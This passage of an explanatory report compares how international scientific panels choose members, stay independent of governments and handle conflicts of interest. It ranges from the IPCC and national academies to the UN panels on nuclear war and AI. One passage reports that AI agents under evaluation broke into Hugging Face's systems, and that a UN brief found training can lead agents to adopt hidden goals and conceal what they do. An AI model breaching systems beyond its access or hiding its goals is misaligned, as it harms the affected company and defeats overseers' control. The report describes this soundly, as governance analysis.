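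The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the IPCC was fairly tough, although organizations that commission reviews of themselves often get gentle ones. It recommended that the IPCC adopt formal criteria for selecting authors and a conflict-of-interest policy, and that each chair serve for only one assessment. Rajendra Pachauri, the chair who had helped commission the review, was already on his second assessment and stayed until 2015. It seems to have helped that the IPCC didn't choose the reviewers, though one case can't prove this.

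The Dutch physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf co-chaired the council in 2010 and was due to become president of the ISC in October 2026. The leaders of these networks know each other well. That helps when someone needs a committee quickly, but it may also narrow the search for members, even when every academy receives a letter.

### Who belongs to the academies?

Academy members are mostly men, and they tend to be well into their careers. Women made up 19 per cent of members on average across 52 national academies in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2015, according to *Towards gender equality in scientific organizations* (2026), by the International Science Council, InterAcademy Partnership and Standing Committee for Gender Equality in Science. Women are about 31 per cent of researchers worldwide. Their share of members ranges from 2 to 39 per cent across individual academies. It also varies by subject,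 with women making up 31 per cent of academy members in the social sciences, humanities and arts but only 9 per cent in computer science.

The main obstacle to electing more women seems to be nomination. In nine academies out of ten, existing members nominate new ones. In the 27 academies with usable records for 2020 to 2024, women were about 30 per cent of nominees and 36 per cent of those elected. Academies that keep such records may nominate and elect a larger share of women than the rest. Adding self-nomination or publishing the criteria made no significant difference to the share of women.

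The Science Council of Japan increased its share of women members after changing how it nominated candidates. Until 2005 the country's academic societies nominated them, and their lists were overwhelmingly male. The council then gave the job to its own committees, which deliberately looked for women. Women's share of the membership rose from 6.2 per cent in 2003 to 20 per cent in 2005 and nearly 39 per cent in 2023. Fixed six-year terms also helped, because seats open more often than in most academies, which elect members for life. A panel that accepted whatever names scientific unions put forward might also get a mostly male list.

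Figures on age are less complete. *Characteristics and structural imbalances of biomedical academicians in China*, a study of 284 biomedical members of the country's two main academies, found an average age at election of 57.6. Only 37 were under 50. In the United States, *Gender gaps at the academies* looked at psychology, economics and mathematics in two academies. Researchers typically became members about 20 years after their first publication in the 1960s and 1970s, and about 30 years after it in the 2000s and 2010s. At the more recent rate, someone who published a first paper on AI safety in 2016 could expect to join around 2046.

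Some academies are trying to elect younger members and more women. Since 2020 the Royal Spanish Academy of Sciences has required half of its new corresponding members to be under 50 and 40 per cent of its newly elected fellows to be women. The share of women in the academy rose from under 10 per cent to 24 per cent in five years.

Regional balance is the hardest of the three to judge. The IAP's members come from "over 100 countries", so up to about 90 of the UN's 193 member states may have no academy in it. Academies also differ in size, which a count of them doesn't show. The US National Academy of Sciences can elect 120 Americans and 30 foreigners every year, according to its page *Organization and Leadership*, while the Spanish academy has 72 senior fellows in all.

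But academies can nominate people who are not their members. Women hold 58 per cent of the places on the ISC's governing bodies and expert groups, about three times their share of academy membership. The two networks can therefore find people the academies have not elected. A cross-hazard panel would need them to do this every time they chose experts, especially experts on AI.

### How independent are academies?

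Academies generally elect their own members, but many depend on the state for money, buildings or legal status, and several governments have used this dependence to put pressure on them. The IAP therefore overstates academies' independence when it describes them as "free of vested political and commercial interests", although it adds that national governments founded many of them.

| Year | Academy | What the government did | Who chose the members afterwards |
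|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Turkish Academy of Sciences | Issued a decree changing how members are chosen | Government bodies chose two-thirds |
| 2013 | Russian Academy of Sciences | Merged it with two other academies and moved its institutes to a federal agency | The academy, though the government later began vetting candidates for its presidency |
| 2019 | Hungarian Academy of Sciences | Moved its research institutes to a new network, with government nominees on the board | The academy |
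| 2025 | Science Council of Japan | Passed a law making it a separate corporation, with auditors whom the prime minister appoints | The council; until then the prime minister made the appointments, and in 2020 refused six nominees |
| 2026 | US National Academies | Opened an investigation that could end their federal funding | The academies |

Turkey is the clearest case of a government taking over appointments to an academy. Dozens of members resigned, and some of them founded a private Science Academy. Anyone seeking names from a Turkish academy has since had to choose between the two. In Russia and Hungary, the academies kept electing members but lost control of the institutes where many scientists work. Hungarian academicians could still criticise the government, but younger scientists at the institutes had more reason to be careful.

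The American dispute began with a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for federal judges. In January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general attacked the chapter, and the Federal Judicial Center removed it from the online manual. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to remove it from the Academies' own website, and that the attorneys general then suggested agencies consider cutting off the Academies' federal funding. In April, Republicans on the House science committee complained of the Academies' "opaque funding" and "potentially compromised objectivity", according to AIP's *The Week of April 20, 2026* (2026).

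On 19 July President Trump ordered a "suspension and debarment" investigation, which can bar an organisation from federal money. He accused the Academies of "climate fraud", according to *Trump threatens National Academies with debarment. Here's what it is* (Clark and Harvey, 2026). Less than three weeks later the Academies agreed to review the process behind the chapter (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). Their presidents also affirmed support for climate science. The review may well find nothing wrong, and reference manual authors have called the peer review "extensive and rigorous". But the Academies had resisted criticism for six months and agreed to the review only after the president threatened their funding.

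The 1997 law could not have prevented this, because it stops an agency from controlling a committee but does not stop the government from refusing to pay for the next one. *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Academies had already cut their spending on federally sponsored studies in 2025, as the administration cancelled science grants. Private funding has also drawn complaints. One letter that AIP described objected to a committee's support from the Bezos Earth Fund and the Heising-Simons Foundation because of the funders' "progressive environmental leanings".

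An international network is harder for one government to control than a single academy. A government that takes over one of the 153 members of the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) gains one voice in board elections and a chance to nominate friendly candidates, whom the IAP can turn down. The conflict-of-interest check is the weak point, because a captured academy would be vouching for its own people. The International Science Council (ISC) gets most of its money from members' dues. In 2025 it also had support from the US National Science Foundation, a New Zealand ministry and the China Association for Science and Technology, so no one government could easily close it by withdrawing funding.

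Academy nomination is therefore more independent of governments than state delegation. It is probably also more independent than the IPCC's model at the nomination step, where focal points can ignore whomever they like. The procedure protects individual committee members well but protects the academy itself much less, and a panel that relied on one national academy for staff and money would be drawn into that academy's disputes with its government.

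Academies are very good at recognising scientific quality in established fields such as physics, geology and virology, where researchers have judged one another's work for generations. ENUWAR shows that the unions can bring such researchers together across a political divide. Academies are likely to be slower to recognise good AI researchers, because much of the leading work happens in companies and many researchers are decades away from being elected to an academy.

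## What changes when a chair or the UN Secretary-General chooses the members?

Direct appointment lets very few people choose the members, though how freely they can choose varies a lot. Some chairs can pick whomever they like, so a chair who admires a young AI researcher's papers can invite her right away, even if no academy has noticed her. The UN Secretary-General usually has to hold a public call first and balance the list by region and gender.

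Members of the UN's panels on nuclear war and AI chose their own chairs, whereas the panel that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19 started with chairs, who then chose the members.

### Two former leaders pick a pandemic panel

In 2020 the World Health Assembly, where member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) make decisions, asked WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to arrange an independent review of the international response to COVID-19. He therefore had to find people to judge his own organisation. In July he named two co-chairs, Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. He had consulted governments informally, according to the Independent Panel's *Questions and Answers*. He then proposed that the co-chairs choose the other members, according to Health Policy Watch's *Independent Panel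 To Evaluate Global COVID-19 Pandemic Response, Including WHO's Actions*.

Over about eight weeks, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf considered more than 120 names, many of them from member states, and chose 11. They looked for experience of outbreaks, health systems and economics, and for people who knew how WHO works. Governments got regular briefings on the panel's work afterwards, but they had no vote on the members or the report.

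Johnson Sirleaf and Clark (2020), in *Remarks of the Co-Chairs to a Media Briefing Naming the Panel Members*, introduced nine of the 11 members partly by their former jobs. The list included a former president of Mexico, a former finance minister of Colombia and a former British foreign secretary. Only Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese professor of lung medicine, was introduced with purely academic credentials.

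This was a sensible team for an inquiry. The panel had to find out why officials were slow to act, and someone who has run a health ministry knows how warnings get overlooked there. People who have left office can also criticise governments with less risk to themselves. But the list would be a poor model for a scientific assessment because it had few active researchers. A panel that must decide between two models of nuclear winter needs people who can read the code.

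The members also came from a small professional circle. "We have worked together before and I think we make a great team," Johnson Sirleaf said of Clark. Two of the 11 were former heads of the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Precious Matsoso of South Africa had chaired the committee that oversees WHO's emergencies programme, which was part of what the panel had to evaluate.

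Even so, the panel criticized China, other governments and WHO. In a progress report in January 2021, it said that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully a year earlier, although Zhong was a member. Its main report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, followed that May. The panel thought that WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did, and that many governments then wasted February by waiting. It called the existing system "unfit for purpose" and wanted a treaty with legal obligations, according to MDWiki's *Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response*. It also recommended that future directors-general serve a single seven-year term, so that they would never need governments' votes for re-election.

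The academies' 2010 review of the IPCC was also tough, but the pandemic panel shows that a review can be tough even when the head of the organisation picks its leaders. It probably helped that Clark and Johnson Sirleaf had built their reputations outside WHO and had their own secretariat, which was funded from member states' regular dues to WHO and took no other donations. It probably also helped that Tedros needed co-chairs people would trust, because in the week he announced them the United States gave formal notice that it was leaving WHO. Under the same rules, a director-general in a calmer year could have appointed two retirees who would go easy on the organisation.

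### A chair with advisers from 29 countries

The International AI Safety Report gives states an advisory role but no control over the text. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series, and Britain, as host, chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, had more than 100 expert contributors (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one representative to its Expert Advisory Panel. The experts writing the report, led by Bengio, had "full discretion" over its content.

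Suppose an adviser comes from a country whose companies publish AI models for anyone to download, and she thinks a passage overstates the dangers of such models. The writers will read her comments and may find that she has caught a mistake. If they still disagree with her, the passage stays. On UNSCEAR, a delegate with the same objection could hold up the whole report.

This arrangement protects the writers well from governments. It also gives each government someone at home who has followed the drafting and can explain it to ministers, which takes little effort and is probably useful. But nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to any finding.

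The International AI Safety Report has over 100 contributors, so it can draw on more specialists than any panel of 20 or 40, but it is less well protected against the biases of its chair. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and probably has a lot of influence over who writes it, so a reader who thinks he is wrong about something has reason to wonder whether the writers tend to share his view.

### 21 experts on nuclear war

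The UN's nuclear panel began as an academic project. Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security started looking for support for a UN study in 2015, its co-director Zia Mian said in IPS's *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). In 2023 the scientific advisers to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, a group that Mian co-chairs, also recommended a UN study. Ireland and New Zealand took the proposal to the General Assembly.

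The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for the panel on the effects of nuclear war on 1 November 2024, with 144 states in favour, three against and 30 abstaining. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted no. Among the other nuclear-armed states, only China voted yes, and France and Britain reportedly tried without success to persuade their NATO allies to vote no, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, an article from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. These states could not block the panel because the committee decides by majority, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*. The full Assembly passed the resolution on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions.

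Explaining Britain's vote, Ambassador David Riley argued in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear* that a panel "could not produce 'new' evidence" because plenty of research already existed. He also called the panel's aims ill-defined and worried about the cost. He is partly right about the evidence, since the panel will mostly review existing work. But the last UN study of the subject dates from 1988, and climate models have improved greatly since then. The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) also allows the panel to commission new studies.

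The public call closed on 1 March 2025. Guterres then chose the members with advice from UN agencies, and no government voted on the names. He announced them on 17 July 2025, just under seven months after the resolution.

The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* gives each member's employer, so the share who work for governments is easy to estimate. Six of the 21, or 29 per cent, work for or advise state bodies other than universities:

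- Brazil's nuclear energy commission
- Argentina's nuclear regulator
- Australia's nuclear science organisation
- Turkey's food control directorate
- Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons
- the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which does the same for China

The count depends on where one draws the line. The staff at Los Alamos, for example, work for a contractor.

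The list is more mixed than that figure suggests. Sébastien Philippe works in the same Princeton programme that campaigned for the study and advises the ban treaty. Masao Tomonaga survived the bombing of Nagasaki and leads the city's branch of the doctors' federation that attacked UNSCEAR's report on Fukushima. The list also includes an adviser to a nuclear regulator and a scientist from Los Alamos. A chair who wanted to avoid disagreement wouldn't have chosen this group, and a finding that all of them accept will be hard to dismiss as the work of one camp.

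Despite the danger of famine, the UN's list of panel members describes nobody as a crop scientist. Two members work on animal science or nutrition, and the closest to an economist is Peter Klimek, who studies supply chains. Some of the others may know more about harvests than their job titles suggest. The panel can also consult outside experts, but only members can argue for a paragraph until the last day.

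At their first full meeting, in September 2025, the members chose Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, as chair. The vice-chair is Andrew Haines, a professor of public health in London. Britain voted against the panel, but Haines could still join because members serve as individuals. Although the public call was open to anyone, the academies already knew Cetto well. She had been a deputy director general of the IAEA and Secretary General of the International Council for Science, the body behind the ENUWAR study.

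Cetto told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the panel works in three groups (*Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, 2025). One covers the physical effects of the explosions, including fires and climate. Another covers the direct harm to people, farming and ecosystems, and the third covers knock-on damage to economies and governments. The groups planned to meet every two or three weeks, which is a lot for volunteers. Diplomats, scientists and campaigners took part in a consultation on the panel's work in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The assessment was still under way in November 2026, when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) appeared. The final report is due in 2027, so nobody can yet tell how freely the panel will write about the nuclear powers.

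### 40 experts on AI

The General Assembly created the AI panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, but it voted on the panel's members the following February. The United States and Paraguay voted no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 member states recorded no vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

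Before the UN's AI panel was founded, governments argued over how much influence they should have on it. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that his bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and play a bigger part in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to states' nominees, a phrase vague enough for both sides to accept.

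The resolution is stricter about who can serve. No more than two members may have the same nationality or the same employer, and UN staff can't join. The Secretary-General's list had two members each from the United States and Germany, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, had one.

This limit can keep leading experts off the panel. A large share of the best AI researchers work in the United States or China, and once two Americans are on the list, a third can't be added, however good she is. The nuclear panel has no such limit, and three of its 21 members work at American institutions. But much of the AI panel's subject is how schools, hospitals and farms use the technology and what happens when they do, and a researcher in Senegal may know more about that than a third American would.

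The posts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that scientists in poorer countries may lack the time or money to take part. The Assembly partly anticipated this problem by inviting governments, companies and foundations to help pay for travel, on condition that their contributions are public.

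Independence from companies was the only kind of independence that nearly every government wanted. Yet four of the 40 members have their main job at a big American technology firm, according to Oweke. The limits mean that these four come from at least two firms and that no more than two of them are American, but they don't remove the influence that employers may have on their employees. All candidates had to disclose their interests. Ten per cent is a small share, and a panel with nobody from industry would know much less about how companies build and test their models.

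The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed and five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The report covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with the technology.

The panel's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), was bolder. It appeared in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating that summer had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control,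 but it treated a named American company's accident as evidence against those training methods, even though four of the panel's members worked for American technology firms and the US government did not want the panel to exist. A text that needed every government's consent would be very unlikely to have appeared within weeks of the incident.

The panel produced this thematic brief quickly, but such briefs get less scientific checking than the annual reports, as Oweke notes, and the panel released this one in an unedited version.

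Outsiders also can't see how the 40 members reached their conclusions. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published by Tech Policy Press, complains that the report gives a broad consensus and says only that "no member endorses every point". The complaint is fair, because readers would learn a lot from knowing whether the members from industry objected to the same passages, and a short note of dissent would take almost no effort. The panel could still change this, since governments couldn't agree on detailed procedures and left it to write its own. Britain's delegate urged the members to publish those procedures.

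### Where the power to choose ends up

| Panel | Who chose the leader | Who chose the members | Part played by governments | Published by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic panel | WHO's Director-General | The two co-chairs | Asked for the review, suggested names | Main report, May 2021 |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain, as summit host | The chair leads the experts | Each nominates one adviser | 2026 edition, February 2026 |
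| UN nuclear war panel | The members | The Secretary-General | Voted to create it, could nominate | Final report due in 2027 |
| UN AI panel | The members | The Secretary-General, then a vote of the Assembly | Could nominate, voted on the whole list | Preliminary report and a brief, 2026 |

The best argument for direct appointment is that one person can choose the members as a team. IPCC selectors try to do this too, but they have to fill dozens of chapters from thousands of nominations. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf had 11 places and could consider what each candidate would add to the other ten. In 2024, a group of experts that the Carnegie Endowment helped bring together concluded that including more kinds of people wins political support for an AI assessment but makes it slower and less clear about its purpose. A single selector can decide how broad to make the panel given that tradeoff.

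Direct appointment also makes a panel possible when powerful states oppose it. If the nuclear panel had used state delegations, France, Russia and Britain could have left their seats empty or filled them with people assigned to keep the report bland. Instead, they lost a vote and had no further control over the membership.

But Britain and the United States also promised nothing, so a British minister who dislikes the nuclear report in 2027 can say that Britain never wanted it, and an American official can say the same about the AI panel. The panels' authority will have to come from the quality of their work and from the 100 or more governments that voted for them. The AI panel may not last long enough to build that authority. Its members' terms run until February 2029, but the Assembly can decide in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the panel.

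The other danger is relying on one person's contacts, and a public call reduces it less than one might hope. After a very large open call, the AI panel's members elected Bengio as co-chair alongside the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. He now leads both of the main international assessments of AI, which is understandable because few scientists in the field have his standing. But if the two reports agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be under two different leaders. Bengio is also known for warning that people could lose control of AI. The panel's first brief was on that subject, and a co-chair who doubted the danger might have preferred a different topic.

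The Secretary-General's choices are also hard to check. The AI resolution required him to publish his criteria, but neither resolution required him to explain why he chose one candidate over another. The IPCC at least reports how many women, newcomers and Africans its selectors turned down.

Once appointed, these panels are largely independent of governments, more so than UNSCEAR and probably more so than the IPCC, because no government can edit what they write. But the choice of members depends heavily on the character of the person appointing them. A public call, limits on nationality and letting members elect their own chair all make a bad choice less likely. Tedros chose well without any of these rules, but it would be rash to rely on every appointer to do the same.

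When one person chooses the members, the panel's expertise depends on the advice that person gets. For AI, Guterres could turn to three UN bodies that work on digital technology. A selector for a cross-hazard panel would need similar help on every hazard. With an open call, Lucía Paredes, the volcanologist whose ministry had never heard of her, could at least apply herself. A chair who was a virologist would judge the virologists well but would have to ask someone else about volcanologists. Whoever gave that advice would in effect fill the seat, and nobody outside would know who it was.

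## How are conflicts of interest handled?

Some of the best candidates for a panel could gain from its findings. A volcanologist may advise an insurance company, and an AI researcher may own shares in the firm she works for. Panels usually ask candidates to disclose such interests and reject those with the most serious ones. They differ in which interests they count, how far back they look and how much they tell the public.

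### What counts as a conflict

The US National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) defines a conflict of interest as a financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair competitive advantage. Several international panels later copied this definition, in places almost word for word. The interest is usually financial, and the committee's work must be able to affect it directly. It must also be current, so a pending job application counts but the possibility of applying later does not.

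A committee member who owns shares in a vaccine maker has a conflict of interest if the committee is recommending which vaccine to buy. The Academies exclude her even if she is honest, because readers could reasonably doubt a report she helped write.

Bias, unlike a conflict of interest, is a strongly held view or a close association with a group's view, and it doesn't usually disqualify anyone. The National Academies expect members to have points of view, try to balance them, and let any member publish a dissent. They exclude people so committed to a position that they won't consider evidence against it. A known opinion, for example from a speech or an article, normally counts as bias. It can become a conflict if the person also has a duty to defend it, as the current president of a professional society with an official position on the question would.

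An employer's interest in a study can give a committee member either a bias or a conflict of interest. The Academies' example of bias alone is an aerospace company's employee on a broad study of future space missions, in which the company has only a general business interest. If the same employee sat on a committee comparing two rockets, one of them built by her company, she would have a conflict. People also can't join a committee whose central purpose is to review their own work or their immediate employer's, though most committees read some papers by their own members.

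The Academies are unusually strict about staff of the agency that pays for a study, who ordinarily can't sit on the study's committee. The Academies can make an exception for someone with unique expertise who has no part in the agency's decisions on the subject, as long as the study's independence would not suffer. Scientists at national laboratories often qualify, but senior officials don't.

### Undisclosed ties on a drug-pricing committee

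Congress asked the Academies to study whether drug companies were overcharging by selling cancer drugs and other intravenous medicines in needlessly large vials. The committee reported in February 2021 and advised Congress not to make the companies refund the cost of the wasted drugs. According to the watchdog group POGO (2021), at least seven of the 14 members had current or past financial ties to drug companies that were missing from the report. One was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck, which sells drugs in oversized vials. The Academies had disclosed conflicts for two other members and called them unavoidable, which brought the number with industry ties to nine.

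Readers needed to know about those ties to judge the recommendation, although some were in the past and the ties don't prove that it was wrong. Taylor reports in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that the Academies had already promised in 2017 to print members' conflicts in their reports, after earlier revelations about industry ties. But the Academies could still leave out any tie that they didn't class as a conflict.

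The Academies adopted a new policy in September 2021, and POGO objected to several parts of it. Members could ignore any financial asset worth less than $15,000, so someone could own $14,000 of stock in each of ten drug companies and have no conflict under the policy. They had to disclose relevant relationships from the past five years, but past relationships didn't disqualify them. POGO wanted to exclude anyone with a relevant tie in the past ten years, unless the Academies publicly justified an exception. That rule would work in a large field like medicine but could exclude most of the experts in a small one. If 30 people in the world study very large eruptions and 20 have advised an insurer or a government, most candidates could need an exception.

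POGO's case for earlier publication is stronger. When the Academies post a provisional committee online for comment, they usually leave potential conflicts out of the members' biographies. The public therefore has to object to members' interests before the Academies disclose them.

### What the IPCC does with the forms

In its 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council suggested that the IPCC borrow from the American policy. Governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and in November agreed on how to apply it. The policy, last amended in Sofia (IPCC, 2024), covers the Bureau, authors responsible for content, review editors and the professional staff of the technical support units.

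Suppose Ruth Chebet, the invented Kenyan maize researcher, is chosen for the food chapter. A seed company pays her a few thousand dollars a year for advice on drought-resistant maize.

1. Before she can start, she fills in the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024). It covers consulting, research money, investments, patents, testimony for interested organisations, posts in government agencies or advocacy groups, and who pays for her travel. She has to disclose an interest only if it is "significant and relevant", so she makes the first judgement herself.
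2. Working Group II's technical support unit receives the form, and the Working Group Bureau evaluates it. These are the same ten people who chose her.
3. If they are worried, they must consult her, and where appropriate they also give the government that nominated her a chance to discuss the matter. She could give up the consultancy or stay out of discussions about seeds.
4. If nothing resolves the conflict, she loses her place. The only exception is for an author who makes a "unique contribution" and whose conflict the IPCC can manage without harm to the report.

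A separate Conflict of Interest Committee decides on such exceptions and must publish the conflict and the reasons for its decision. It also hears appeals from authors and checks candidates for the Bureau. Its members are the IPCC's elected leaders, who sit on its Executive Committee, and one lawyer each from UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization. Members may not rule on their own cases, but the leaders can rule on each other's.

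The IPCC keeps everything confidential except the exceptions it publishes. It holds the forms and the records of its deliberations for five years after the end of the assessment cycle, then destroys them. If Chebet agreed to stay out of the passages on seeds, readers of the chapter would not know. If she had ended the consultancy a week before filling in the form, she probably would not have had to disclose it, because the questions are about current interests.

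The IPCC adopted only some of the reviewers' suggestions. According to an IPCC background paper for the May 2011 meeting, the reviewers had also pointed to American rules on authors reviewing their own or their employer's work, on signs of a fixed position, and on regular confidential discussions of conflicts. The IPCC's policy has no rule about reviewing one's own work, which is understandable because the leading expert on a subject has usually written many of the papers that a chapter must assess. But a team could at least assign the passage on a disputed paper to somebody who didn't write that paper.

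In March 2013 the committee reviewed all 45 forms from members of the Bureau and the Task Force Bureau and found no conflict of interest, according to the IPCC (2018). Some committee members had worried earlier about how little information the forms contained, and the committee had agreed to ask the 13 elected members of the Executive Committee for more detail. Because the forms contained so little information, the finding is weak evidence that there were no conflicts. Outsiders can't check it, since the forms are secret.

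### Secret members, an activist and an oil company

WHO provided the best-known example of the harm secrecy can do. In June 2009 it declared an influenza pandemic on the advice of an emergency committee and kept every member's name secret except the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. A year later the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had done paid work for the drugs' makers. The experts had acknowledged such ties elsewhere, but WHO didn't mention them in the guidance.

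WHO named the committee in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. By then the pandemic had turned out milder than many had feared, and governments had bought large stocks of drugs and vaccines. An outside review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. Publishing the names and interests a year earlier would have exposed the members to lobbying, but would also have let WHO answer the accusation with facts.

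The IPCC drew criticism in 2011 over an interest that was never secret. In May it published a report on renewable energy and led its press release with the claim that renewables could meet close to 80 per cent of the world's energy needs by mid-century. The figure came from the most optimistic of more than 160 scenarios. Sven Teske of Greenpeace had helped develop that scenario and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. Critics, some of them strong supporters of action on climate change, said a campaigner had in effect reviewed his own work.

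The policy that governments adopted the same month would probably not have excluded Teske, because it does not treat a sincerely held view as a conflict when the person has nothing to gain personally. The American rule on reviewing one's own work might not have excluded him either, because his scenario was one of many in the chapter. The more serious mistake was to put one scenario at the top of a press release without explaining where it came from. The IPCC list of experts at the 2024 scoping meeting in Kuala Lumpur also includes Teske, now affiliated with a university in Sydney and nominated by the Australian government.

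That list also includes Mustafa Babiker, a Sudanese citizen at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Saudi Arabia, an Indian research institute, the advocacy group Third World Network and the IPCC's Bureau all nominated him. He had already been a coordinating lead author in the Sixth Assessment's volume on cutting emissions, so the Working Group Bureau must have evaluated his form. Under the rules, it would have found no conflict, agreed on a remedy with him, or sent the case to the committee for a public exception.

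It isn't clear whether an oil company's economist has a conflict of interest under the policy, and a Bureau could defend either answer. An interest can be a conflict if it creates an unfair advantage "for any person or organization", which could include his employer. But the policy also describes a conflict as a case where an individual could secure "a direct and material gain". If his salary doesn't depend on what the report concludes, he may gain nothing directly, even if the company has billions of dollars at stake.

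The policy doesn't cover the experts at the scoping meeting, although the outlines they draft can determine whether a chapter discusses closing oil fields at all. One Aramco employee among more than 200 experts couldn't have settled that alone, and the meeting also included people from WWF, Climate Action Network, an investment firm and the US State Department. Still, having everyone who drafts an outline fill in the same form as the authors would take little effort.

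IPBES had a similar dispute over its 2016 assessment of pollinators. The authors included employees of Bayer and Syngenta, which made insecticides that many scientists suspected of harming bees. IPBES had selected them before it adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2015, and critics complained in *Nature*. The assessment still reported evidence that these insecticides harm wild pollinators. Two company scientists in a large team evidently could not keep that finding out, though nobody can tell whether they softened the wording elsewhere.

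### Rules at four other bodies

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the part of WHO that judges whether substances cause cancer, can bring in people with conflicts of interest as invited specialists. They answer questions and join discussions but don't write about the cancer data or take part in the final classification. IARC posts participants' names before the meeting and publishes their relevant interests with the result.

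| Body | Which interests count | What happens to someone with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| IPBES | Current interests, much as in the IPCC | Much as in the IPCC |
| IARC | Interests from the past four years | Can attend as an invited specialist but has no say in the classification |
| UN panel on chemicals, waste and pollution | Disputed: current interests only, or the past four years as well | In the 2023 draft, exclusion, with a public exception for a unique contribution |
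| UN AI panel | Candidates had to disclose their interests before appointment | Company employees can serve, but no more than two members can share an employer |

IARC's method would suit questions with a clear final verdict, such as whether a chemical causes cancer. It fits a long assessment less well, because a chapter's emphasis depends on hundreds of small choices and there may be no single vote to exclude anyone from.

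Governments created the chemicals panel in June 2025, and it still has no agreed conflict-of-interest policy. The UN Environment Assembly decided in 2022 that the panel should be able to deal with conflicts of interest and protect commercially sensitive information, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023). These two aims conflict, because a company could use the protection to withhold data that critics need to check its scientists' claims.

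UNEP's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023) follows the IPCC's text closely but improves on it in two ways. First, a single committee would review every conflict-of-interest form, so the people who picked an expert would not also be the first to clear her. Second, a conflict would exist where an individual "or an organization" could gain from the panel's work, which would make it much harder to argue that an oil or chemical company's employee has no conflict.

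In June 2024, delegates were still arguing over whether the policy should refer to WHO's procedures (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) lists what remained open eighteen months later. IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, wanted the panel to look back four years, publish all participants' potential conflicts and cover partner organisations too. It also wanted to delete wording that would let experts omit interests they considered insignificant, and have the committee judge significance instead.

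The four-year rule seems a sensible compromise between the IPCC's questions, which cover only current interests, and POGO's ten years. Publishing everything is harder to justify, since it could put off good people who have nothing to hide but don't want their savings made public. A panel could publish employers, consultancies and research funders and keep the rest confidential.

None of this was settled at the panel's first plenary. Delegates couldn't agree on rules of procedure, and the session ended without an adopted agenda, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). Ninety member governments attended an informal meeting in Bangkok in October to work on the rules, but the plenary has yet to resume, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*. If a new panel leaves its conflict-of-interest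 policy to a later negotiation, it may wait years for one.

### Governments, careers and causes

Most of the scandals have involved companies, and the rules reflect this. *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* (2023), a paper by scientists who wanted strict rules for the chemicals panel, describes the tactics people use to manufacture doubt about harmful products. Its recommendations also cover competing political interests, which panels find much harder to police because governments write the rules, nominate many of the experts and employ some of them.

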